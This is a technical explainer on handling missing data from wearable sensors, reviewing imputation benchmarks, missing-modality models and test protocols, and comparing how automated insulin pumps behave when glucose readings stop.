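| Signal and gap | Last value | Straight line | BRITS | SAITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
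| Heart rate, typical | 0.527 | 0.394 | 0.366 | 0.377 |
| Heart rate, severe | 0.735 | 0.608 | 0.481 | 0.533 |
| Oxygen, typical | 0.148 | 0.129 | 0.173 | 0.247 |
| Oxygen, severe | 0.501 | 0.419 | 0.503 | 0.494 |
| All nine signals, severe | 0.535 | 0.420 | 0.354 | 0.380 |

BRITS had the lowest error on heart rate, and its advantage grew with the length of the gap. Filling the gap with a straight line worked better for blood oxygen, which hardly changed from minute to minute. The BRITS figures are for a version that the team modified to include the time of day and daily rhythms. They chose that version using the test data, so its reported error may be a little too low.

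Training on realistic gaps cut the error of BRITS in severe gaps by 43%, from 0.618 to 0.354, and that of SAITS by 20%. BRITS's original training mostly covered moments when all the other signals were present. Heart rate and the interval between beats predict each other almost perfectly, but this helps little in a real gap, when both are missing.

Both models produced too few high heart rates and too few very long or very short intervals between beats. These values might change before a seizure, so a forecasting system trained on the filled data could lose the signs it needs. The team couldn't test this because the participant's seizure diary was only weekly. With one wearer, the study can't show which model would work best for other people, so its method of copying real gaps is easier to reuse than its ranking of the models.

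### Six kinds of missing data in OpenMHC

*OpenMHC* provides a much larger test, with data from 11,894 iPhone and Apple Watch users. Its imputation task hides known values in six patterns. Each score below is the percentage by which a method reduced the error compared with carrying the last value forward. A negative score means the method did worse.

| Pattern | What the benchmark hides | Straight line | BRITS | LSM-2 |
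|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Half-hour pieces of single signals | +47.1 | +8.4 | +81.1 |
| Temporal slice | All signals for 30 to 60 minutes at a time | +56.8 | −10.7 | +61.1 |
| Signal slice | Whole signals for the full day | 0.0 | +45.1 | +86.7 |
| Sleep gap | Everything except sleep status during sleep | −4.1 | −31.5 | +44.7 |
| Workout gap | Heart rate and energy use during workouts | +15.1 | +38.1 | +53.6 |
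| Intensity failure | Heart rate and energy use while heart rate exceeds 160 for at least five minutes | −15.9 | −45.1 | −32.7 |
| All six | | +21.5 | +6.8 | +61.4 |

LSM-2 here is the benchmark team's own version of Google's model for incomplete data. It had the best overall score among the methods that used one day of data, and a version that used a week of data reached +64.7. A product team reading only the bottom row would choose one of these two versions.

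In the intensity row, by contrast, every other method in the benchmark did worse than carrying the last value forward when heart rate went above 160. The last reading before such a stretch is probably already high, while the other methods may pull the estimate back towards normal. Even so, carrying the value forward would almost never trigger an alert set to fire above 160, because the benchmark hides readings from the minute heart rate crosses 160, so the last visible reading is almost always at or below that threshold.

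In the sleep row, filling each signal with its most common value scored +74.4, far ahead of LSM-2, largely because people take no steps while asleep. That score is little evidence of whether the method could recover an unusual heart rate at night.

As in the Garmin study, training mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained BRITS to recover hidden ten-minute stretches of data, its overall score rose from +6.8 to +49.0. A poor result from an off-the-shelf model may therefore reflect its training more than its design. Among the age and sex groups in the benchmark, women had the lowest scores for 14 of 15 methods. The typical participant was a white man, so a team should check imputation error separately for each group it intends to serve.

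### Where filling helps and where it should stay out

Imputation is useful in practice because many existing models can't run without complete inputs. Hussein, Belkhouja and colleagues, in *Energy-Efficient Missing Data Recovery in Wearable Devices*, found that losing one sensor could cut a model's accuracy by up to 20%. For each combination of missing sensors, their method searches in advance for the fixed fill pattern that best preserves the model's usual outputs. The device stores these patterns in a table and looks up the right one when a sensor fails. With one sensor missing, accuracy stayed within 5% of its normal level on four datasets covering activities, gestures and brain signals.

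The stored pattern is the same whatever the wearer is doing, so it doesn't estimate the true signal. Filling the gap with it is acceptable for telling walking from sitting when the other sensors provide enough information. But it would be meaningless if displayed as a heart rate, and it can't reveal an event that only the missing sensor would have recorded.

Researchers analyzing finished recordings have a stronger case for filling gaps. *Presenting DiaData for Research on Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) pooled glucose datasets with up to 88.8 million missing values. Throwing out every day with a gap would waste a lot of good data, and Cichosz and colleagues warn that excluding low-coverage days can bias the results. The DiaData researchers consider interpolation suitable for short gaps but would probably remove gaps of four hours or more. *Examining Share plus*, a protocol for a trial in older adults,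 interpolates only gaps of up to about 20 minutes and uses multiple imputation for longer ones.

Even in research, leaving the gap empty can be the better choice. *Assessing the Accuracy of CGM Metrics* (Cichosz, Kronborg and colleagues, 2025) compared six imputation methods on two-week glucose records with 5% to 50% of the data missing. According to Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues, the study concluded that leaving out the missing stretches often gave more accurate glucose summaries than filling them. A research team can report results with and without the gaps filled and see whether its conclusion changes.

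For live alerts, the case against filling is much stronger. The fill contains no new measurement, and a normal-looking value can stop the device from warning that data are missing. A forecast can still be useful if, for example, glucose was falling quickly when the signal stopped, because software can warn of a likely low before the next reading arrives. An estimate may therefore add a warning, but it should not cancel one or reset the timer on a missing-data alarm unless its whole uncertainty interval lies on the safe side of the threshold and the team has tested the interval on gaps that occurred during real emergencies.

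### Labelling what the sensor did not measure

The software should label every estimated value as an estimate and never count it as a reading. It should keep the original gap in the record and store the estimate separately, with the method and the uncertainty interval. Any program that receives the estimate should also receive the label. Calculations of data availability should include only measured values, so that filling gaps can't make a failing sensor look reliable.

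The wearer's main screen should show the last measured value, its time, and a notice that no new reading has arrived. A chart of past data can show estimates as a dashed line with a shaded range, if the line looks clearly different from measured data even without colour. Clinicians should first see the summary from measured readings, with the availability beside it, and then the summary that includes estimates. For the night in the example, the wearer and the clinician should both see "No glucose readings between 02:00 and 03:00. The sensor may have missed a low."

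## Building and testing a model that works with sensors missing

Software has to fill gaps in the data only if the model needs complete inputs. A team can instead build a model that accepts data from whichever sensors are working. The team then has to test that model with sensors missing, because a good score on complete recordings doesn't show how the model behaves when sensors drop out.

The scoping review *AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Cardiovascular Conditions With Wearable Devices* covered research up to July 2024, and none of its 19 studies dealt with missing data. Developers of heart monitors therefore have few published tests to copy. Most of the studies recorded people for a single session or a day, so their data would include little of the loss that builds up as people tire of a device.

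### The right answer without a sensor

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate, and the patient has a pulse of 110. Among patients with that pulse, 80% have normal oxygen and a 5% risk, and 20% have low oxygen and a 60% risk. If the oxygen sensor drops out for a reason that has nothing to do with the patient, the best estimate is the average over both groups:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 60% = 16%

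Filling the gap with a normal oxygen value would give 5%. A model trained on many examples with oxygen hidden at random can learn to output 16%.

Now suppose the probe comes off more often when oxygen is low, perhaps because breathless patients are restless, so that half of the patients without a reading have low oxygen. Their risk is 0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 60% = 32.5%. A model trained on random gaps still predicts 16%, about half the true risk. To correct this, the team needs training data from real dropouts with recorded patient outcomes, rather than a different model design.

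A model trained on real dropouts may learn to treat a missing reading as a sign of illness, and that link can weaken when the manufacturer changes the adhesive or nurses start reattaching probes sooner. To see how much a model could rely on such patterns, a team can train a simple model on the gaps alone. If the simple model predicts illness well, part of the main model's accuracy may come from wearing habits.

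### Five designs

A mask is an extra set of inputs that marks each value as present (1) or missing (0). Models need one because software usually standardises readings, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and then fills in missing values with zero, which also means "average" on that scale. If the average heart rate is 70, a missing reading and a real reading of 70 both become 0, and the model can't distinguish them. With a mask, the model receives (0, 1) for the real reading and (0, 0) for the missing one.

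The mask does little good if the training data contain no gaps. Modality dropout creates them by hiding whole sensors at random:

1. Take a training example with all its sensors.
2. Hide each sensor with a set probability, always keeping at least one.
3. Replace the hidden signals with zeros and mark them in the mask.
4. Train the model to give the correct answer from what remains.

The probability of hiding each sensor determines how often each combination of missing sensors appears in training. If a device has five sensors and training hides each one independently 20% of the time, about a third of the examples are complete. Only 2% are missing a particular pair and nothing else, and 0.6% have a single sensor left. If two sensors share a battery, the team should hide them together far more often than independent hiding would.

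*Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) adds a "teacher" to this kind of training, which is a slowly updated copy of the model that processes the undamaged recording. The main model, the only one used after training, processes two damaged versions and learns to identify the activity while keeping its internal summary close to the teacher's.

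Another option is to encode each channel separately and combine the results afterwards, so that a missing channel can't distort the encoding of the others. But the model then has less opportunity to learn fine timing between channels, such as the delay between a heartbeat on the ECG and the pulse at the wrist. Ray, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActivityNarrated*, encode up to 15 motion sensors separately and pass the encoded signals to a language model, along with a line of text listing the body positions that supplied data.

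A team can also train a separate model for each combination of working sensors. This takes three models for two sensors but 31 for five, and each model must be validated separately. The *CardioFusion-AI* results with only one sensor working suggest that this is a strong option for a device with two main sensors.

Hussein and colleagues at Washington State University rejected separate models because a wearable has too little memory and would have to keep switching between them. That is why they use one classifier with the table of stored fill patterns described in the previous section. They build the table as follows:

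1. Train the classifier on complete recordings and slightly altered copies, so that it tolerates small errors.
2. For each combination of missing sensors, start with a random fill pattern.
3. Run the classifier on a complete recording, then on the same recording with the pattern in place of the missing sensors.
4. Adjust the pattern to reduce the difference between the two sets of output scores, and repeat across the training data.
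5. Store the final pattern.

With n sensors, the table needs 2ⁿ − 2 patterns, or 30 for five sensors. It used less than 1 MB on all four test datasets, while a neural network that generated the missing data needed up to 81 MB. Looking up a pattern used less than 10 millijoules, compared with nearly a joule for the network on brain signals. The team measured this on a development board, so a watch maker would have to repeat the measurement on its own chip.

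The table below gives the average accuracy, in per cent, as more sensors go missing.

| Dataset | 1 missing | 2 missing | 3 missing | 4 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, 5 accelerometers | 94 | 84 | 71 | 51 |
| Activities, 3 accelerometers | 93 | 77 | – | – |
| Finger gestures, 4 channels | 96 | 86 | 63 | – |
| Brain signals, 6 channels | 85 | 85 | 84 | 81 |

On three of the four datasets, accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when a second sensor went missing, although the paper's introduction describes accuracy as within 5% of normal even with two sensors missing. Accuracy was also much lower than average for some combinations of missing sensors, with a standard deviation of 11 points when two of three accelerometers were missing.

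### How LSM-2 learns from incomplete days

Most of these methods start with complete recordings and damage them. Google's LSM-2 trains on recordings that already have gaps. Each example is one day of 26 signals, calculated every minute from five sensors. The software cuts each signal into ten-minute pieces, which gives 26 × 144 = 3,744 pieces a day. Xu and colleagues then train the model as follows:

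1. Mark every piece that is really missing. This is the inherited mask.
2. Hide some of the recorded pieces as well. This is the artificial mask.
3. Combine the masks, so that a piece counts as missing if either mask marks it:

   M = M_inherited ∨ M_artificial

4. Encode only the pieces that remain.
5. Put the same "missing" marker in every empty place and have the model reconstruct the day.
6. Score the reconstruction only where the artificial mask hid a real value, because nobody knows the true value in a real gap.

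For each example, the software randomly applies one of three artificial masks. The first hides 80% of pieces at scattered places to imitate noise. The second hides half of all time slots across every signal to imitate a watch that is off the wrist. The third hides half of the signals for the whole day to imitate a sensor that is switched off.

Training is fastest when every example in a batch has the same number of pieces, but the amount of data actually missing varies from day to day. The "adaptive" part handles this by removing a fixed half of the pieces before encoding and making the model ignore any missing pieces that remain. This cuts the computation to about a quarter.

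In use, the model averages its encoding over the pieces present, without filling the gaps first, and a simple classifier turns the average into a prediction.

The training data came from 60,440 people in spring 2024. The paper gives the total as 40 million hours, which fits the 1.6 million days it reports elsewhere. It also gives a total of 3.58 million person-days, or about 86 million hours, so the two totals can't describe the same set of data.

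### What happened when Google removed sensors

Xu and colleagues tested the model by removing every signal from one sensor or all signals from one part of the day. They compared it with its predecessor, LSM-1, which needs complete inputs, so they filled the gaps in its data by interpolation. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of true cases found with the share of positive results that are correct.

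| Task and missing data | LSM-2 | LSM-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, without PPG | 0.65 → 0.61 | 0.64 → 0.57 |
| Activity, without the accelerometer | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.47 → 0.14 |
| Activity, without one part of the day (average) | 0.47 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.26 |

LSM-2 held up better in 11 of 12 such tests. Both kinds of mask contributed. Training without the inherited mask lowered F1 for activity from 0.474 to 0.445, and using only scattered artificial gaps lowered F1 for anxiety from 0.683 to 0.637.

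The small loss on hypertension may reflect the task more than the model. High blood pressure is a long-term condition, and other signals can provide evidence of it. LSM-2 can also estimate age from the same data (with a correlation of 0.72 to true age), so it may recognise hypertension partly from signs of age, since older people have it more often. Recognising an activity depends much more directly on the movement sensor, and LSM-2 lost more than half its score without it. Detecting a fall or a seizure is more like recognising an activity than recognising hypertension.

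The artificial masks also rarely simulate the failure of a whole sensor. Ten of the 26 signals come from PPG. If the software chooses the 13 signals to hide without regard to their sensor, as the paper's description suggests, it hides all ten in only about 1 in 18,600 of those examples. When some PPG signals remain visible, the model can often reconstruct a hidden heart rate from the intervals between beats, which a real PPG failure would also remove. The real gaps in the training data include such failures, but the model isn't scored on reconstructing the missing signals. Hiding all of a sensor's signals together would be a simple improvement.

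Removing night-time data reduced the F1 for hypertension by 5%, while removing a daytime period reduced it by 0.4% on average. The researchers connect this difference to medical evidence that night-time signals are especially informative about blood pressure. They may be right, but the night ran from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. and each daytime period lasted four hours, so the night test removed three times as much data.

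### A week with only the nights left

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed far more data in *WavesFM*. Their model summarises PPG and movement signals in 15-second stretches, averages the summaries into five-minute blocks, and looks for patterns across the 2,016 blocks in a week. A learned "missing" marker replaces any empty block. During training, the model receives only an eighth of the blocks and has to reconstruct the summaries of the others.

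The team tested WavesFM on 58 self-reported characteristics, including diseases, medicines and drinking habits. Its average area under the curve fell from 0.767 with complete weeks of data to 0.742 with only the data from midnight to 6 a.m. A version that ignored the order of events during the week fell from 0.750 to 0.719, and one that used calculated features such as heart rate fell from 0.729 to 0.695. WavesFM's drop was the smallest, but by less than 0.01, and it already had most of its lead with complete weeks.

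Losing three-quarters of each day's data reduced performance so little partly because participants had an average of 11.7 weeks of data, so the nights alone could supply up to about 490 hours per person. The result is encouraging for a feature that screens for long-term conditions in people who take their watch off during the day, but it doesn't show that the model could detect an event that happened while the watch was off.

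### Losing channels and losing stretches of time

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six model architectures on nine medical and wearable datasets. It used five conditions, which were the complete data, 20% or 50% of channels removed entirely, and 20% or 50% of the time removed from each channel in short blocks. It ran each combination of architecture, dataset and condition three times, for 810 runs in total.

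Averaging the published results over the nine datasets gives these areas under the curve:

| Model | Design | Complete data | Half the channels missing | Half the time missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | Separate channels | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| MIRA | Separate channels | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.786 |
| ShaSpec | Shared and sensor-specific encoders | 0.799 | 0.780 | 0.784 |
| Flex-MoE | Mixture of experts | 0.782 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
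| FuseMoE | Mixture of experts | 0.777 | 0.687 | 0.738 |
| Maestro | Mixture of experts, trained with modality dropout | 0.858 | 0.798 | 0.818 |

A mixture of experts is a network in which a router sends each input to one or more specialised parts. On these averages, ShaSpec lost the least performance, followed by the separate-channel models and then the mixtures of experts, although Zheng and colleagues describe the separate-channel models as the most stable when whole channels vanish. Maestro lost more than any of those three but still had the highest score in every column. A team should therefore choose a model by the performance that remains, not by the size of the drop.

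The ranking of models can change with the kind of gap, so a team that tests only one kind could pick the wrong model. On one intensive-care dataset, FuseMoE scored best of the six models (0.793) when half the recording time was missing, but second worst (0.616) when half the channels were missing. This dataset has 42 channels and only 48 hourly time steps, so losing a channel removes a measurement that nothing else replaces.

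The choice of measure can also mislead. On the same dataset, with 20% of channels missing, ShaSpec's area under the curve was 0.645, slightly higher than with complete data, but its F1 was 0.000, so it correctly flagged almost none of the patients who died. The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and that ranking can stay the same even when every score falls below the alert threshold.

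### How far modality dropout protects

Maestro was trained with modality dropout, which hides sensors at random, and the chance of hiding each sensor rose gradually to 40%. On PPG-DaLiA, a wearable activity dataset, Maestro's area under the curve was 0.956 with complete data, 0.931 with 20% of channels missing and 0.864 with 50% missing. It ranked second of six models with complete data and last with 50% missing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that modality dropout protects a model only up to the rate used in training.

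This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 50% test exceeded Maestro's training limit on all nine datasets, yet Maestro came last on only one, PPG-DaLiA. Its performance on that dataset also dropped more than the other models' when blocks of time were missing, so something else about the dataset may have caused the poor result. Training the same model with several different limits would test this directly. Until someone does that, it is safer to train for the most sensor loss the team expects.

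### When diffusion helped and when it hurt

Zheng and colleagues also used a diffusion model to fill gaps in 12-lead ECGs, then trained three of the classifiers on the filled recordings. With half of each lead missing in short blocks, filling the gaps raised Flex-MoE's area under the curve from 0.706 to 0.744 and CLIMB's from 0.798 to 0.812. ShaSpec barely changed. With half of the leads missing completely, all three did worse with the diffusion model's filling than with the missing leads set to zero, and Flex-MoE's F1 fell from 0.461 to 0.341.

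The researchers argue that a missing lead leaves the diffusion model with too little information, so the classifier learns from poor reconstructions. This explanation is incomplete for an ECG, because some leads can be calculated exactly from others. Lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I. Where such a relationship exists, a team should use it before trying a generative model.

### Training and testing on the same gaps

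In *MuteBench*, every model except Maestro that was tested with half its channels missing had also been trained with half its channels missing. The results therefore show how well a model can do when its developers know in advance how much data it will lose. They are much weaker evidence of how a model will do if it has mostly had complete data before a sensor fails.

The gaps were also random, so they were unrelated to the patient's condition. In the example of the patient with a pulse of 110, a model that answered 16% would score well on this benchmark, and the results would never show that the true risk was 32.5%.

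### Scattered gaps are the easy case

Fan and colleagues compared five kinds of failure, each with a different arrangement of gaps, in recordings of daily activities from 19 sensor units spread over the body. The table shows F1, in per cent, with about 30% of the data missing each time. MCSTN is their own model.

| What is missing | Standard transformer | MCSTN | MCSTN without its mask |
|---|---|---|---|
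| Nothing | 85.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Scattered values | 84.0 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| Blocks of time | 83.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 |
| Single axes of movement | 77.2 | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| One type of sensor within a unit | 78.1 | 91.6 | 83.2 |
| Whole units | 79.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |

The transformer lost about 2 points with scattered gaps and short blocks, but 5.6 to 8.3 points with the structured failures. Deleting values at random therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is, just as it made imputation look more accurate than it was in the glucose tests. The small loss from short blocks is also less reassuring than it looks, because each example lasted only one second and none of these gaps resembles an hour on a charger.

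Removing the mask from MCSTN made almost no difference with complete data or scattered gaps, but it lowered performance by more than 8 points when one type of sensor failed and the rest of the unit kept working. The researchers suggest that the model can recognise a completely silent unit without the mask, but needs it when only some of the unit's channels are zero.

The team trained every model in the table with all five kinds of simulated failure. This training also improved each competing model it tried by 0.95 to 4.64 points, so other teams can use the training without adopting MCSTN.

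The recordings also had real gaps, which the team had filled by interpolation for the main tests. When they kept those gaps and retrained the models, MCSTN lost 2.2 points and DeepConvLSTM, a widely used network, lost 6.4. Interpolating test data before measuring accuracy may hide a loss of this size.

These tests are still fairly easy, because the training data included the same kinds of simulated failure and earlier recordings from the two people tested. The model takes 3.78 milliseconds per example, but the team ran its experiments on a data-centre graphics processor, so this figure is a poor guide to the model's speed on a watch.

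### A test protocol

The studies above leave out many of the failures that matter most in a medical product, but a team can combine and extend their methods. It should first freeze the model, including its alert threshold, because nobody will retrain a watch at the moment its sensor fails. It can then run these tests on recordings with known events, comparing each damaged recording with its intact version:

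1. Replay real gaps. Copy the pattern of missing data from actual users, across all sensors at once and at the same time of day, and apply it to the test recordings. Include the users who lose the most data.
2. Remove each sensor, then each pair. Five sensors give 5 + 10 = 15 conditions. Remove every signal calculated from the sensor, and add any larger group that shares a battery or radio.
3. Go beyond the training severity. If training hid up to 40% of the sensors, test 50%, 60% and 80%, and include the longest gaps seen in real use. Look for the point at which performance collapses.
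4. Make gaps coincide with events. Start some just before the event, some at its onset and some partway through.
5. Get the mask wrong. Replace a sensor's signal with noise or a frozen value while the mask still marks it as present.

The last test is needed because a failing sensor often keeps sending data. A model that performs well when data is marked as missing may still give a bad signal full weight if the quality check fails to flag it.

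For the fourth test, the team can control how strongly gaps depend on events. Let z be 1 during an event and 0 at other times, and set the chance of a gap to

P(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

When b is zero, the gaps are random. Raising b moves them towards the events, and lowering a at the same time keeps the total amount of missing data constant.

Suppose a model catches 90% of events with all its sensors and 40% without the main one. If the main sensor is missing in 20% of events, the model catches 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 40% = 80% of them. If it is missing in 60% of events, the model catches only 60%, even though the total amount of missing data may be the same. The team rarely knows how often the main sensor will be missing during events, so it should report results for a range of rates and identify which would make the product unsafe.

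### What to report

The main result should be the model's sensitivity in the worst condition, at the alert threshold the product will use, reported with the number of false alerts. An average over 15 conditions could be excellent even if the model misses almost every event during one common sensor failure. The team should also check the worst condition separately for each group of users.

Small tests make sensitivity in the worst condition hard to measure. Even if the model misses nothing, a test needs 29 events in a condition to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 90%. Picking the lowest of many results also tends to make the worst condition look worse than it is. If true sensitivity is 90% in all 15 conditions and each test uses 50 different events, the lowest result will be around 83% by chance. Retesting the worst condition on new events before drawing conclusions corrects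 for this.

Calibration shows whether the model's stated risks are true. Among patients given a 16% risk, about 16% should deteriorate. To measure it, the team sorts predictions into groups of similar risk and calculates

Calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |observed rate_g − average predicted risk_g|

where n_g is the number of predictions in group g and N is the total. It needs a separate figure for each pattern of missing sensors. In the oxygen example, the model is wrong by 16.5 percentage points when the probe comes off. If those patients make up 5% of the data, they add at most about 0.8 points to the overall error, which is easy to overlook.

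Some models abstain, giving no output, when too much sensor data is missing. This is often sensible, but it can make sensitivity look better than it is. If a model abstains during 30 of 100 events and detects 63 of the other 70, its sensitivity is 90% when it gives an output and 63% overall. The team should report both figures. It should also report the share of time the model abstains, separately for events and ordinary periods, because a rate of 5% overall can hide a rate of 30% during events, when patients need the model most.

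## Deciding what the device does when data stop

When a model withholds its output, the watch, patch or pump a person is wearing still has to do something. The designer must decide how long the device waits, what it does in the meantime, whom it alerts, when it shuts off and how it restarts. Automated insulin systems show these choices most clearly because they adjust a drug dose every few minutes, so they can't just leave a gap in a chart when data are missing.

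### How long the device can wait

The fastest plausible fall limits how soon a low can follow the last reading. Subtracting the time needed to respond gives the longest gap the device can tolerate:

Tolerable gap = (last value − danger threshold) / fastest plausible fall − time needed to act

Suppose the last glucose reading was 110 mg/dL, the threshold is 70 mg/dL, glucose can fall by 2 mg/dL per minute, and a response takes 10 minutes. The tolerable gap is (110 − 70) / 2 − 10 = 10 minutes. After 10 minutes without data, the device can no longer rule out a low that comes too soon to prevent, although the wearer's glucose may be steady.

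The answer depends heavily on the last reading and on the assumed rate of fall. These figures keep the threshold at 70 and the response at 10 minutes:

| Last reading (mg/dL) | Tolerable gap at 2 mg/dL per minute | Tolerable gap at 4 mg/dL per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 minutes | None |
| 110 | 10 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 150 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 180 | 45 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 250 | 80 minutes | 35 minutes |

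The device has to measure the gap from the last reading, not from when it notices a missing one. If a sensor reports every five minutes, half of a 10-minute allowance has passed by the time the first reading fails to arrive. The sensor's delay uses up more. If glucose was falling by 2 mg/dL per minute and the sensor runs 10 minutes behind, a reading of 110 mg/dL means a true value of about 90, and the delay has used up the whole allowance.

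Ten minutes is also a short time to wake up, find sugar and absorb it. A guide to the Omnipod 5 pump, supported by its manufacturer, Insulet, tells users to wait 15 minutes after treating a mild low so that glucose has time to rise. If waking takes another five minutes, the response takes 20, which again reduces the tolerable gap at 110 to zero. Cutting the insulin dose works more slowly than eating because insulin already under the skin keeps acting.

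### What a fixed time-out assumes

Manufacturers generally use a fixed time-out instead of a calculated one. ADCES, a US association of diabetes educators, published a comparison of five automated insulin systems in July 2026. Two of them, the Omnipod 5 and Tandem's pumps, change how they deliver insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data, whatever the last reading was.

Turning the formula round gives the lowest last reading at which a time-out is soon enough:

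Lowest safe last reading = danger threshold + fastest plausible fall × (time-out + time needed to act)

For a 20-minute time-out, that is 70 + 2 × (20 + 10) = 130 mg/dL, or 190 if glucose can fall by 4 mg/dL per minute. Many people with diabetes go to bed with readings below 130. Automated systems are designed to produce such readings, so the time-out is least protective on nights when the system has been working well.

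A fixed limit still has advantages. Users can learn it, engineers can test it, and it does not depend on the last reading being right. If a sensor reported 180 when the true value was 120, the formula would allow 45 minutes instead of 15.

A device could use the shorter of the fixed limit and the calculated gap. But no gap is tolerable for a wearer at 90 mg/dL, and people would soon stop wearing a device that woke them for every late reading. The pump can first hold back any extra insulin without sounding an alarm, then wake the wearer only if the gap continues. Holding back insulin won't stop a fall that is already under way, so the alarm still needs a deadline.

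### Five insulin systems without a sensor

An insulin pump delivers a steady background dose, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or high glucose. An automated system adjusts some or all of these doses based on sensor readings. US law requires such systems to keep therapy safe when communication fails, and the five systems in the ADCES comparison do this in quite different ways.

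| System | Fallback starts | Insulin delivered | What the user must do | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | No figure given | "Safe Basal", a rate set by the algorithm without glucose-based changes or automatic corrections | Enter a finger-prick reading before the "time to exit" runs out | Manual mode if there is no entry, and another finger-prick to leave it |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | 20 minutes | Programmed basal rates, no automatic corrections | Nothing | Manual mode until data return, then automation restarts by itself |
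| Omnipod 5 | 20 minutes | A basal rate set by the algorithm, without glucose-based changes | Nothing | No time limit, and automation resumes when data return |
| twiist | After more than 15 minutes, and within 30 | Programmed basal rates | Nothing | Manual mode until data return, then automation restarts by itself |
| iLet | No figure given | Automated doses based on finger-prick readings and past needs | Enter readings when asked | Insulin stops after 72 hours and restarts when the sensor reconnects |

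Falling back to a programmed rate can increase the insulin dose. Suppose the controller pauses insulin because glucose is dropping, and then the sensor stops sending data. A pump that returns to its programmed rate twenty minutes later will start delivering insulin again with no evidence that glucose has stopped dropping. The ADCES comparison lists no exception for this case. A safer rule would use the lower of the programmed rate and the controller's rate just before the gap, at least for the first hour or so.

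The Omnipod 5 comes closer to this. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for its original controller states that a user in the limited mode receives no more than the pre-programmed basal insulin. The guide supported by Insulet describes the limited dose as a static rate based on recent delivery. Both can be true if the pump sets the rate from recent delivery and caps it at the pre-programmed rate.

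A cap based on the programmed basal rate works well only if that rate is current. According to ADCES, programmed basal rates affect automated dosing on the Tandem pumps and twiist, so a badly outdated rate will probably be noticed in daily use. They do not affect it on the Omnipod 5 or the 780G, so an outdated rate can go unnoticed until the sensor fails. If a teenager now needs 0.8 units an hour and the old program allows 0.5, five hours in limited mode leaves them 1.5 units short. The software has both rates and could prompt the user to review the program when they diverge.

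The iLet has no programmed settings that can become outdated. The user enters a body weight, and the algorithm learns the rest. But without programmed rates, the pump also has no manual mode to fall back to. Instead, it uses what ADCES calls BG-run mode, in which the wearer's blood glucose meter replaces the sensor. The iLet's FDA submission, as reproduced by Innolitics, describes this as a way to continue insulin "temporarily", with the basal dose based on past requirements.

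The comparison includes no injury rates for these modes, so it does not establish which is safest. The Omnipod 5's main clinical study, described in the FDA summary, followed 240 people for 13 weeks without a control group. Three had severe low glucose, which the investigators did not attribute to automated dosing, and one had diabetic ketoacidosis after a suspected problem at the infusion site. Four events are far too few to judge how the limited mode performs during a long gap in sensor data.

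### One night, two systems

If a wearer's sensor sends a reading of 110 mg/dL at 02:00 and then nothing until morning, the Omnipod 5 and the iLet would handle the night in almost opposite ways. The timeline below assumes that the wearer sleeps through every alert until 07:00, that they are in their first week on the iLet, and that the iLet first prompts for a finger-prick at 02:15.

| Time | Omnipod 5 | iLet |
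|---|---|---|
| 02:15 | – | Asks for a finger-prick reading |
| 02:20 | Enters limited mode and shows "Limited" on the app's home screen | – |
| Shortly after 03:00 | Sounds the missing-sensor alarm | – |
| 03:15 | – | Stops insulin because no reading has arrived |
| 07:00 | Basal insulin still running | 3 hours 45 minutes without insulin |

The Omnipod times come from Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) and an older Insulet guide. The alarm sounds only when the pump has received no readings for more than an hour. The pump then beeps every 60 minutes, while the controller or phone sounds and vibrates every 15 minutes until someone responds. Limited mode continues until readings return or the user switches to manual mode.

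The iLet gives experienced users more time than new ones. Beta Bionics' *Patient Success Worksheet*, an undated training document from the manufacturer, says that new users must enter a reading every hour and answer each alert within an hour. After the first week, both intervals become four hours. An experienced user who slept through the 02:15 alert would therefore stop receiving insulin at 06:15, only 45 minutes before waking. A new user who answered every alert would prick a finger five times before 07:00.

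If glucose fell by 2 mg/dL per minute from 02:00, it would reach 70 mg/dL at 02:20. The iLet's request would come at 02:15, and a wearer who got up and tested would see the fall. The Omnipod's alarm would come at about 03:00, some 40 minutes after glucose reached 70. By the formula, an alarm after an hour is early enough only if the last reading was at least 210 mg/dL.

If glucose rises instead, the danger comes from the iLet stopping insulin. If the sleeping new user is still at 110 mg/dL when insulin stops at 03:15, and glucose then climbs by 1 mg/dL per minute, it reaches 300 at 06:25. The Omnipod user gets basal insulin all night. The amount may be a little too high or too low, but it is probably closer to what they need than none. The iLet's approach therefore suits someone who reliably wakes up. For someone who doesn't, the Omnipod's is better as long as they are not already heading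 for a low.

If the iLet enters BG-run mode at about 02:00 on Monday, it reaches the 72-hour limit at about 02:00 on Thursday, when the wearer is probably asleep again. A warning on Wednesday evening would give them time to find a new sensor or arrange injections. The pump displays recent daily insulin totals, which can help a doctor work out doses for injections. Beta Bionics advises users to always have a spare sensor, which prevents most of these problems.

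### Whom to tell

An Omnipod 5 wearer with a Dexcom sensor can have a second source of warnings, because readings also go to Dexcom's own app or receiver. If the sensor has lost only its connection to the pump, that app can still sound an alarm for low glucose, and if the sensor itself has failed, the app can report the loss of signal. According to ADCES, Abbott's own apps and reader do not work alongside the Omnipod app, so a wearer with one of Abbott's Libre sensors has to use the Omnipod app. Because two people with the same pump can have different protection, the safety analysis has to cover each pairing of pump and sensor.

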